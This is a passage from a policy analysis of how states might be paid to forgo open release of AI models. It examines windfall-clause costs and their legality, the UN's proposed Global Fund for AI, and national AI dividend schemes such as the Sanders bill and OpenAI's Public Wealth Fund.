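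Investors value money less the longer they have to wait for it. The estimate takes 10% off each payment for every year of delay, because that is roughly the return that investors in internet software companies expect. A dollar due in 2060, 41 years after signing, is then worth 0.9^41 dollars, or about 1.3 cents. The whole endless series of payments is worth

$488.12 billion × 0.9^41 ÷ 0.1 ≈ $64.9 billion

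and because the firm has only a 1% chance of owing it, the expected cost of signing is about $649 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million in cash that year, also in 2010 dollars. Signing would cost about 60% more than that, but only once.

Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the more usual way to apply a 10% discount rate, gives about $1.08 billion. Changing the assumptions affects the estimate much more than changing the method. The following estimates all use the original method and the same annual payment.

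| Chance of a windfall | Discount rate | Years until the first payment | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 41 | $0.65 billion |
| 10% | 10% | 41 | $6.5 billion |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | $17 billion |
| 1% | 3% | 41 | $47 billion |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | $170 billion |

The figures for a windfall in ten years are on the high side. A firm that earned the same share of today's smaller world economy would owe about $209 billion a year, so a more careful estimate would be less than half as large. A firm with a 10% chance of a windfall within a decade would still face an expected cost more than 100 times the original $649 million.

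### What a court would allow

Directors cannot give away shareholders' money at will. Delaware, where many of the largest American corporations are registered, lets companies make charitable gifts but requires directors to act in the company's interest. Courts there usually defer to directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, though a gift must also be "reasonable". They use the federal tax code as a guide to what is reasonable, and it lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income.

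The report found only one Delaware case that tested the limit, *Sullivan v. Hammer*. One side valued a company's gift to a museum at 7% of the company's net income, and the other at 15% to 17%. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right.

A windfall payment could be much larger than that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost when the firm signs. They compare it to share options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. In hindsight this was absurdly generous pay for a small company, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them, because nobody knew how valuable they would become.

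Directors can weigh the clause's low expected cost against some immediate benefits. Customers may think better of the firm, and researchers who want AI to benefit everyone may be more willing to work there. Governments may be less inclined to seize its profits or tax them heavily.

For all but the biggest windfalls, the clause might be lawful without the expected-cost argument. Nvidia would owe only about 0.5% of its current profits. If gross world product is $115 trillion, a firm's total payment stays under 10% of its profits until they reach about $2.2 trillion, and under 15% until they reach about $4.4 trillion. The argument is needed mainly above those levels, where the payments would also be most useful for a bargain between states.

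Chinese law may be more favorable to a windfall clause. It includes a provision that companies "bear social responsibilities", and the government encourages corporate giving. But the provision is aspirational and courts do not enforce it, and O'Keefe and colleagues say none of them is an expert on Chinese law.

The clause is easiest to sign for firms that will probably never owe much under it, because the legal case for signing weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that firms with a clear prospect of enormous profits will be less willing to sign, and call their project urgent for that reason. If the expected cost reached $170 billion, it would exceed Alphabet's entire after-tax profit in 2025, and directors could hardly defend it as a modest gift in return for goodwill.

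### A cheap promise is a small payment

If a pledge has a low expected cost to the firm, it also offers little to a state deciding whether to forgo open release. If the Chinese government accepted the original assumptions, it would value one firm's entire pledge at $649 million, and it would receive only part of that money. Pledges from ten such firms would be worth $6.5 billion, far less than the $40 billion that the state in the example would lose.

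O'Keefe and colleagues answer a more general form of this objection, that a clause which costs firms so little cannot do the public much good. They reply in part that some benefits do not depend on anyone paying. People may be less anxious about AI if they know they will share in any windfall, and a public promise may encourage other firms to use AI for the common good. This does not help much with open release, because reassurance does not compensate a state for lost customers and influence.

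The more useful part of their reply is that shareholders discount the future steeply, but society has no good reason to discount lasting harms, such as an extreme concentration of power, that way. A government that discounts the future less steeply might also value the pledge far more than it costs the firm. At a discount rate of 3%, the pledge is worth $47 billion, 72 times its cost to shareholders who use 10%. On paper, that would be enough to pay the releaser state in the example.

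A government would have to be very patient to accept this promise. Its software industry would start losing foreign customers at once, but the first payment would come four decades later, and there would be a 99% chance of no payment at all. The state would also be paid only if AI became enormously profitable, in which case the models it had kept its developers from publishing might have been worth much more than it expected.

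The report also suggests that signing may cost shareholders less than it seems. A firm that made trillions while many people lost their jobs would probably face heavy taxes or expropriation anyway, so it would have lost some of the money it paid under the clause even without signing. Foreign governments would have the most to gain from the clause replacing a national tax, because such a tax mainly benefits the country that collects it. But if the firm were American, part of the cost would fall on the US Treasury, and Congress could object. O'Keefe and colleagues would let an appropriate tax replace the clause, but they have in mind a fair global tax, not a poorly designed national one.

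Firms could promise to pay more and sooner. If the rate in the second bracket were 10% instead of 1%, Nvidia would already owe about $13.5 billion a year. Its directors would then need a better justification for the pledge than its low expected cost. Developers of closed models might have one if states agreed not to release models openly in return for the money. These developers would gain customers if free competitors disappeared, so they could defend the payment as an ordinary business expense.

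Competition authorities might object to companies joining together to keep rival products off the market. Even the charitable version of the clause carries some competition-law risk. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, warns regulators could decide that widely publicised adoption distorts competition and declare the clause void, but considers this unlikely.

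### Who would hand out the money?

A signatory would contract with one or more distributors, organisations that would spend the money or pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues want distributors to do as much good as possible with each dollar, resist corruption and have the public's trust. They also want firms to be comfortable with the arrangement. They sketch three possible systems.

Experts in fields such as public health and economics would run the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and give grants to the projects that most improve people's lives. They would come from several countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own. The fund might also limit how much any one country receives. The Windfall Trust would make everyone alive an equal beneficiary, and could pay them or invest on their behalf. The AI for Good Fund would have teams that use AI to work on problems in health,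 the environment and infrastructure, guided by the UN's development goals. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives could jointly control the body that oversees these teams.

None of these systems would give a state a reason to forgo open release. People in China would receive their equal shares from the Windfall Trust whether or not Moonshot released its next model openly. The Wellbeing Fund's limit on grants to any one nation would make a large payment to China difficult, even if the fund's managers thought that was the best use of the money.

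As alternatives, the report mentions that distributors could give money to national governments, and that every country might receive a fixed amount each year, possibly in proportion to its population, to make the scheme politically acceptable. A condition could be added to the yearly payment, so that a country would lose its share in any year it allowed a forbidden release.

But population would be a poor basis for setting the amounts. France, for example, has less than one percent of the world's people, but its developers publish open models. A conditional payment to a foreign government would also look less like charity, which could weaken the argument that Delaware law permits it.

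Shareholders might also suspect that the clause would give managers more power. Delaware's courts seem to let executives direct corporate gifts to their favourite charities, and one of the report's suggestions for winning firms over is to give them some influence over how the money is spent. Executives might then help direct hundreds of billions of dollars that would otherwise belong to shareholders. This would also be a problem for a bargain over open release, because executives with a say over payments to states could favour governments that were good to their business.

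The managers of the distributing organisations would have a lot of power too. For the Wellbeing Fund, the report proposes requiring several managers to approve each grant, letting colleagues veto suspicious grants and creating a procedure for removing corrupt managers. It also borrows a legal scholar's idea of "contract plaintiffs", outsiders who would have the right under the fund's charter to monitor the managers and sue them for misusing money. These safeguards cover only the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause would leave control of advanced AI itself in private hands.

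### Paying in shares

Investors may prefer a firm that has not signed the clause, because they would keep more of any windfall. Signatories could then fall behind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that firms could reduce this risk by paying in shares.

A firm might give the distributor a contingent convertible bond, a security that turns into shares once the firm's profits or market value pass an agreed level. The new shares would dilute existing shareholders, so part of all later profits would go to the distributor. The firm could still raise money by selling new investors preferred shares, which would have first claim on the profits. This arrangement is better for the firm than a fixed cash obligation, but it makes the distributor's income less certain, since the firm could keep putting other investors ahead of it.

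Such bonds might suit a releaser state better than a promise of cash decades away. If the contract allowed the state to sell them, it could get some money as soon as investors took the prospect of a windfall seriously. The shares would carry no votes, so the state would have no say in what the company built or whom it served.

*England & Wales & Windfalls* finds that company law would make a share-based clause practically impossible if a company had not changed its constitution and its shareholders were opposed. Google DeepMind would not have this problem, because Alphabet owns all of it. The report also mentions limiting how much each share can pay out and giving the excess away, much like the limit OpenAI once placed on its first investors' returns.

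### Has anyone signed?

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI helped fund the research for the 2020 report but has not adopted its schedule. Neither Nvidia nor Alphabet has promised to pay the sums calculated above.

One of the three proposed distributors, the Windfall Trust, has a real organisation named after it. The organisation began as a project to design a fund in which everyone on Earth would hold a share, with payments going first to the people most at risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, began turning the project into a separate organisation in late 2024.

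The Trust now mostly works on economic policy. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for AI's economic effects. It has published a collection of policies for responding to job losses and other disruption, and intends to help countries develop their own plans, according to Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. Yelizarova has argued for a global dividend funded by shareholdings and taxes as well as voluntary pledges.

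In August 2026 the Trust received a grant from OpenAI to expand its working groups on AI and the economy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. It will also start an international group on economic preparedness and coordination. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists total funding for the programme's 14 projects as $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. The projects are to run for six months and report in 2027.

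## What is the UN's Global Fund for AI, and has anyone paid into it?

The Global Fund for AI, a proposal that has circulated in the United Nations since 2024, would collect money now and spend it in countries that have almost no AI of their own, whereas the windfall clause would pay out only if AI companies became enormously rich. Paying states not to release models openly would require an institution that collects money from many payers and passes it to governments with conditions attached. The UN has already sketched such an institution, though nobody there designed it to influence open release.

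### From an expert panel to a request for options

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Its final report, published in September 2024, recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", the gap between the few countries that build AI and the many that can barely use it. The fund would help countries in every region get enough skills and equipment to judge what AI could do for them, adapt models to local needs and join international projects.

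*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN, 2025) reports that the advisory body found no existing fund with the size and mandate to do this. The UN's existing pooled funds, such as its Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, struggled to attract private money, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay anyone outside the UN system. A fund that pays only within the UN system could not pay governments to refrain from releasing AI models openly.

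Governments took up the idea the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement that the General Assembly adopted as an annex to resolution 79/1. They asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the advisory body's recommendations into account, but they did not create a fund. The only milestone on *Objective 5.9*, the UN web page that tracks this request, is the submission of a report, which the UN could complete without receiving any contributions. The page marks it as completed.

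Guterres's report, numbered A/79/966 and dated 2 July 2025, is the fullest description of the fund so far.

### Five tiers, and a minimum for the lowest

The report divides countries into five tiers of "AI maturity", because a country with unreliable electricity needs different help from one with its own data centres.

| Tier | Name | A typical country at this level | Likely sources of money for AI |
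|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Weak power and internet, very few experts, usually no AI strategy | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or ministries, trial projects in health, farming or schools | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
| 2 | AI ready | National data centres, better university courses, the first start-ups | Development banks and patient investors, alongside philanthropy |
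| 3 | AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in business and public services, a skilled workforce | Development banks, patient investors and public-private partnerships |
| 4 | AI developers | Its own large general-purpose models and leading research | Private shares and loans |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 countries and help some in tier 1. Private investors rarely put money into AI there because the returns are too low for the risk. Most recipients would be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states.

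Each tier 0 country would get what the UN report calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", made up of some trained people, some computing power, usable local data, the ability to reuse models that others have trained, a national strategy and links to other countries. A little domestic equipment and rented cloud computing might be enough at first. A national AI centre would look after the shared equipment and lead the training. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84 percent of the least developed countries.

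With this minimum, a health ministry could try out a few uses of AI, and a parliament could draft AI laws with some idea of what it was regulating. Talented graduates would have more reason to stay. The country's diplomats could contribute usefully to international talks on AI, including any about open release. A government with no experts of its own can hardly judge what it would lose if China and the United States stopped publishing models.

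Guterres suggests starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, which would move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable. If the fund split this money equally among them, each would get $11 million to $33 million, or at most about $8 million a year for four years. That could pay for training courses and a modest computing centre. The fund would be tiny compared with the industry's spending, since $3 billion would cover about six days of Alphabet's planned investment in 2026.

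At the Global AI Summit on Africa in early 2025, African leaders resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI across the continent, twenty times the UN's upper figure. The UN report is cautious about this and other recent announcements, several of which had no clear source of money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 of the continent's countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from these announcements.

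### Who would decide

The UN fund would work like existing multi-donor trust funds in development aid. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies and others, including representatives of recipient countries, would make the operational decisions. Independent experts would assess proposals, and an advisory group would let small donors and civil society give their views and keep commercial interests from dominating. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and it would close once it had met its goals.

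Grants could depend on results, an idea Guterres borrows from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. That fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and ties its money to targets agreed in advance. A country might receive an AI grant in stages, for example one payment after training a certain number of specialists and another after opening its computing centre.

Two cheaper arrangements would accompany the fund. One is a forum where existing donors could compare plans and avoid paying for the same project twice. The other would match countries with in-kind donations, such as computing credits or courses. Companies might offer services at cost or below the market price in exchange for access to new markets and talent, but a country could come to depend on the company that gave it the credits.

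### Where $3 billion might come from

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money, each according to its capacity. The plan sets no formula for their shares and no penalty for giving nothing, so Guterres adds several less conventional sources.

The one with the largest potential is a contribution from technology companies. A group of major platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". To raise $3 billion at the top rate, the companies would need

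$3 billion ÷ 0.0005 = $6 trillion

of transactions. At the bottom rate they would need $30 trillion. The first figure is about 5 percent of a gross world product of $115 trillion, and the second is about 26 percent. If the companies had four years to raise the money, they would need $1.5 trillion a year at the top rate or $7.5 trillion at the bottom.

Whether those sums are realistic depends on which transactions count, which the report doesn't specify. If only a company's own sales counted, a firm with annual revenue of $300 billion would give $150 million a year at the top rate, and five such firms could fill the fund in four years. At the bottom rate, it would take 25 such firms to fill it in the same time. If a platform also counted every purchase that other businesses made through it, the rate would apply to a much larger total.

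Contributions would be voluntary, so any company could leave the scheme, and a company that stayed would bear a small cost that its competitors avoided. The precedents in the report were more binding. One is the airline ticket charge that finances Unitaid, a global health agency. France and several other countries made their charges compulsory, but the ticket charge has still raised just a little over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace the Global Fund for AI would need about 23 years to reach $3 billion.

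Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar small contributions. Development banks could increase the total by lending money alongside the fund's grants, although recipients would have to repay the loans.

Bonds can provide money sooner. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, has benefited from them for years. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi gets the proceeds at once. The donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years of their use.

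Donors still pay the full amount eventually, plus interest. At 4 percent annual interest, raising $3 billion now would require donors to pay about $370 million a year for ten years, or $3.7 billion in total. Bonds help when spending early does more good than spending late, as with vaccines. That is less clearly true of computers, which go out of date within a few years.

If the vaccine model were used to pay states not to release AI models openly, its pledges would appeal to those states because they would bind the payer's future governments for 20 years. But its bonds would be dangerous because they deliver all the money at the start, and only continuing payments give a state a reason to keep holding back. A trustee could therefore hold the bond proceeds, pay them out year by year, and return what remained to the donors if a forbidden release took place.

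The last source is debt swaps, in which a creditor country would cancel part of what a poor country owes and the poor country would spend an equivalent sum on AI. A government that owed Germany $100 million, for example, could keep that money at home and spend it on training and equipment. Guterres describes this as immediate relief for the budget, but the relief is limited if the entire sum must go to AI. A government that was never likely to repay in full could end up spending more than before. Debt swaps would be of no use in a bargain with China, which is itself a major lender to developing countries.

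Nvidia would owe $1.35 billion a year under the windfall clause, enough to fill the Global Fund for AI in a little over two years.

### A year of appeals

In February 2026, Guterres asked for the top of his range, telling the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that "our target is $3 billion," according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He said this was less than one percent of the annual revenue of a single technology company, which is true only of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year. In the official text of the speech, he says the General Assembly had encouraged his call, although the Compact had asked only for options.

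In July, delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres said there that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and he called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison, as reported in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He asked governments to back the fund and promised to "shortly submit" his recommendations for it to the General Assembly. He had not yet submitted them when he spoke in Shanghai on 17 July.

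A UN-supported network for sharing knowledge about AI with developing countries moved faster than the fund. Guterres had invited governments to nominate institutions for it. More than 20 had done so by July, and by November the network had 27 centres, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Nominating an existing institute costs a government little, so these nominations are weak evidence that the same governments would pay into a fund.

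AI came up in 128 of 194 national statements at the General Assembly in September, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). American speakers opposed UN control of AI. President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At a Security Council meeting that week, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance".

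Neither man was speaking about the fund, and a voluntary fund for training and computers would not govern anyone. American companies could also contribute without a vote in Congress. Still, this administration seems unlikely to be among the first donors, and without the United States the fund would lack the government with the most influence over American AI profits.

Guterres raised the fund again on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN news report, still describes it as something he "has proposed". The summit ended with a call for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also suggested regional pools of specialised AI chips that several countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for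 multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such pools would do part of the fund's job whether or not the fund is set up.

News coverage and UN speeches up to early December 2026 contain no pledge or payment to the Global Fund for AI, and no sign that Guterres has delivered the recommendations he promised in July. He spent the year looking for support and would have had good reason to announce a large contribution, though a donor may have made a pledge that nobody publicised. He leaves office at the end of December, so any further campaign for the fund will probably fall to his successor.

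The UN already has a working Digital Cooperation Fund, which is easy to confuse with the Global Fund for AI. According to its annual report, DCF (2026), it helps carry out the Global Digital Compact and supported its first open-source project in 2025. Donations to it are separate from the $3 billion Guterres wants for the Global Fund for AI.

### Would the fund compensate anyone for restraint?

Even if donors filled the fund, a grant would depend on what a country built with it, such as a training programme or a computing centre, and no recipient would have to promise anything about publishing models. Such a promise would be empty anyway, since the recipients would be dependent states.

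Of the states that could make a meaningful promise not to release AI models openly, China and the United States plainly fit the UN report's description of tier 4, and France at least comes close. According to the report, countries in that tier may not need basic support and can drive progress "through open research and cross-border partnerships". Guterres therefore hopes these states will share more of their work.

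The fund would also help countries use open models. The report explains that building a large model from scratch is expensive and that licences for closed ones often cost a lot. Open models let developers in poor countries adapt an existing system at far lower cost, and the ability to reuse trained models is one of the four basic capacities a country needs to leave tier 0. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, Guterres (2026) told his hosts in Shanghai that developing countries needed "open models countries can adapt" and called China's open source strategy "an enormous global success".

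So if paying states not to release models openly worked, the fund would lose something it relies on. How much it would lose depends on which models the agreement covered. States could forbid the open release of models above some level of dangerous capability and still allow the release of weaker ones, which are enough for much useful work, such as helping a clinic read X-rays. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a thematic brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that systems built for particular tasks had already brought documented benefits in health and farming. The panel also found that developing frontier models is not the only route to AI capacity.

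However, the loss would grow over time if the line stayed where it was while closed models improved, because businesses that could afford the closed models would pull further ahead of those that relied on free ones. The loss would also be greater for speakers of languages with little training data. According to the panel's brief, systems that do well in English can do badly in these languages, and their safety protections can be easier to get around. Open weights let local developers work on both problems themselves instead of having to persuade a foreign company to do it.

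### Turning it into a payment

To pay states not to release AI models openly, the fund would have to choose recipients by the models they could release instead of by need. China would then be a candidate for the largest grant, and Chad would get nothing.

The results-based grants would be easier to convert. Instead of setting a target for trained specialists, the fund could require that no developer in the country had published a forbidden model that year. This would be easier to check than most arms agreements, since anyone can download a published model and test it. But leaks and anonymous uploads would cause disputes about whose model it was. The committees would also need people who could measure a model's skill at hacking or biology, which takes different expertise from judging a plan for a national AI centre.

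The fund would also have to keep paying for as long as the models remained dangerous, because a state whose payments ended would be free to release them. By contrast, a country keeps its trained teachers and its data centre after the grants for them end. The fund would need far more money, too. In the earlier example, a single state would lose $40 billion by forgoing open release, about thirteen times Guterres's target.

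Such a fund would also face the American objection to global governance. Somebody would have to define which models are forbidden, decide whether a government had done enough to prevent a release, and cut off its money if it had not. Kratsios could fairly object to that as global governance, but he could not fairly object to a computing centre in Malawi on the same grounds.

I doubt that the development programme would survive if it shared a budget with payments to states for not releasing models openly. One large payment could use up the whole fund. Foundations and development banks that exist to help poor countries might have to withdraw. The governments that have supported the fund would see its money go to countries with the world's most advanced AI, in exchange for an end to the free models that their own developers use.

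Keeping payments for restraint in a separate account would protect the development money. Governments worried about cyberattacks or engineered viruses could pay into that account, while foundations and aid agencies went on financing development. But if the payments led to fewer open releases, development costs would still rise. If paid access to closed models cost each of the 92 vulnerable states $10 million a year, the bill over four years would be about $3.7 billion, more than the whole fund. The governments paying for restraint would have to count that as part of the price.

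The fund as Guterres designed it would be better suited to compensating dependent states than to paying China. It already serves those states, and it could buy them access to closed models or computing power if states agreed to stop releasing the strongest open models. This would give China no reason to withhold its models, but it might make an agreement less unpopular among the countries that had no say in it, and it would replace a little of what their developers had lost.

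In return for help moving up the tiers, the fund could also ask countries to promise not to release dangerous models if they ever became able to build them, following the pattern of the nuclear treaty. Governments in tier 0 would give up almost nothing by agreeing, because they have nothing to release. But the fund is supposed to close after it has brought countries to tier 1 or 2, so it would have no more grants to withhold by the time any of them could break the promise.

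## Would AI dividends reach other countries?

The UN's fund would take money from rich countries and spend it in poor ones. Most politicians who want to share AI's profits have started with their own voters. Their plans would create an *AI dividend*, a regular payment to people or states, funded by taxes on AI companies or the use of their products, by company shares held in a public fund, or by voluntary company donations. A releaser state could in principle receive such a dividend for not releasing models openly, but few of the plans would send money abroad.

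| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | Would foreigners receive anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | Companies and landowners | Adult US citizens | No |
| Sanders bill (2026) | Shareholders of large AI companies | People in the United States | No, unless they live there |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (2026) | AI companies that donate shares | US citizens | No |
| South Korean "citizen dividend" (2026) | Companies with very high AI profits | South Koreans | Apparently not |
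| AI Growth Bond, international version | Whoever finances the share purchases | People or governments in many countries | Yes |
| Open Global Investment (2025) | Investors, who buy their own shares | Those investors | Yes, if they can afford shares |

### Taxes on AI and its users

American progressives have suggested taxing the electricity that data centres use, or taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). One bill would spend the revenue from a token tax on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants to tax technology companies to help workers who lose their jobs to AI (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026).

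These plans are about American jobs, but foreigners might help pay for them. If OpenAI raised its prices to cover a token tax, a bank in Lagos using its models would pay more, and the extra money would help build houses in Ohio. A company in Lagos that ran a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers would probably avoid the tax. A token tax could therefore win customers for open models, and China could then want more in return for no longer releasing them.

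A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that taxing tokens or computing power penalises people for adopting a new technology. It also points out that the soaring value of AI companies' shares does not yet reflect taxable profits. An ordinary profits tax would collect little from a company that is still losing money, whereas a government that takes shares in the company does not have to wait for profits.

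### Half of every large AI company

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American Equity Fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. According to a blogger's digest, minami's *Summary*, companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value each year, in dollars. The fund would pay every adult citizen.

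A yearly transfer that reduced each investor's stake by 2.5% would cut a 10% holding in a company to about 7.8% after ten years (10 × 0.975^10) and to less than 5% after 28. A Japanese pension fund that owned American shares would lose part of its holding just as an American fund would, but its pensioners would receive no dividend.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would take much more, and all at once, by making AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales give half their equity to a public fund. A press release from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values the fund at about $7 trillion. A 5% dividend would come to $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

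The companies could not easily pay out that much cash today. For the fund to receive $350 billion a year on its half of the shares, they would have to pay $700 billion a year to all their shareholders, about twice what Nvidia and Alphabet together have recently earned after tax. Otherwise the fund would have to sell some of its shares every year.

Sanders argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, and according to 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, he wrote in The New York Times that the wealth it creates must therefore benefit humanity. People in Kenya and Brazil also contributed to that knowledge, so his argument supports a global dividend better than an American one. But if the fund divided the $350 billion among everyone on Earth, each person would get $43. Americans would lose about 96% of their payment, and few senators would want to defend that loss to voters.

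The American version is popular. In a July survey, 69% of respondents supported forcing AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). But according to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

The bill could affect whether companies release models openly, even though it would pay nothing abroad. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block company decisions it thought harmful. With half the votes in Meta's AI business, it might be able to stop Meta from publishing a model's weights. The US government has almost no such power over open models now.

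Huang and Manning's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* gives another reason to take shares early. If governments wait until AI has made a few companies enormously rich, those companies may be powerful enough to avoid the taxes that would pay for a dividend. They could also be powerful enough to break a windfall pledge. A state that already owned part of a company would not need to enforce the tax or the pledge, though it would still have to keep its shares.

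### A gift of 5 percent

AI companies have also offered to give shares away. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would hold shares in AI companies and other businesses and give every citizen a stake in their growth. The Decoder notes that the paper is mostly about the United States, though OpenAI writes that the solutions "must ultimately be global". Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, has suggested a similar dividend for his country.

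President Trump said in June that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the American public. Industry sources expected them to give between 1% and 5% (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*). A July report said OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June, so a 5% stake would be worth about $42.5 billion.

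*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition in return. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever the company lost customers to a free Chinese model. That might make Washington more willing to pay China to stop publishing models, but it could just as easily make Washington keener to ban Chinese models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes government stakes because he fears they would merge state and corporate power.

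### How Alaskans keep their dividend

The Alaska Permanent Fund, the nearest American precedent, invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents an annual dividend. It holds more than $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Since 1976 the state constitution has required Alaska to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the fund, and it forbids legislators from spending the principal. Residents must apply for the dividend each year and must have lived in Alaska for all of the previous calendar year.

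Because almost every voter gets a cheque, politicians see drawing on the fund as risky. In 1999 Alaska asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and about 83% said no. But the state constitution protects only the principal. In 2016, after oil income collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later.

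A dividend for foreigners would be much easier to cut. If a governor can halve a payment to people who vote, Congress could end one to people in China or Kenya with very little political risk.

Alaska also has few people to share its money with. The fund holds about $120,000 for each resident. Holding that much for everyone on Earth would take almost $1,000 trillion, more than eight times the world's annual economic output. Alaska's money also comes from oil that companies already sell, whereas an AI fund might hold shares in companies that have yet to make a profit.

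### Twenty-nine dollars each

The windfall clause could raise far more than today's companies would give. A single firm earning 2% of gross world product would owe about $240 billion a year under its schedule. Among 8.2 billion people, that is

$240 billion ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ $29

each. The table compares this with other possible sources and assumes that any fund holding shares pays out 5% of their value every year. The third row uses the value of the AI companies that Sanders's estimate implies, about $14 trillion.

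| Source of the money | Yearly total | Per person in the US | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's current profits, under the windfall clause | $1.35 billion | $4 | 16 cents |
| 5% of OpenAI's shares | $2.1 billion | $6 | 26 cents |
| 5% of every large AI company's shares | $35 billion | $100 | $4 |
| One firm earning 2% of GWP, under the windfall clause | $240 billion | $700 | $29 |
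| The Sanders fund | $350 billion | $1,000 | $43 |

Twenty-nine dollars means much more to a family in extreme poverty than to someone in New York, where it buys a restaurant meal. Dennis and colleagues say nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. If the whole $240 billion went to them, each would get about $340 a year, or almost a dollar a day. A donor who wanted to do the most good would probably prefer this to equal shares for everyone.

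Neither choice would persuade a government to promise not to release models openly. With equal shares, China's 1.4 billion people would receive about $41 billion a year in total, slightly more than the $40 billion that the state in the earlier example would lose by keeping such a promise. But the Chinese government, which would have to make the promise, would receive nothing unless it taxed the payments.

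A payer could make the individual payments conditional, so that everyone in China lost their $29 if a Chinese developer published a forbidden model. Alaskans use their votes to defend a payment of $1,000, but Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out and would probably not put much pressure on it over $29.

Paying the Chinese government directly would give the money to those who decide whether to restrict open releases. It would also be cheaper, since the payer would not have to give the other $199 billion to people elsewhere. The government could still pass the money on to its citizens if it wanted their support for the agreement.

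Dennis and colleagues warn that sending AI's profits through governments raises concerns about transparency and political interference, and that letting outsiders choose the recipients within a country may also cause resentment. A deal to prevent open release could still work despite some corruption, because a government that wasted the money could still keep its promise. But taxpayers in the paying country might object to the waste. Even ordinary aid is hard to win support for, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income.

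### Shares for people and governments abroad

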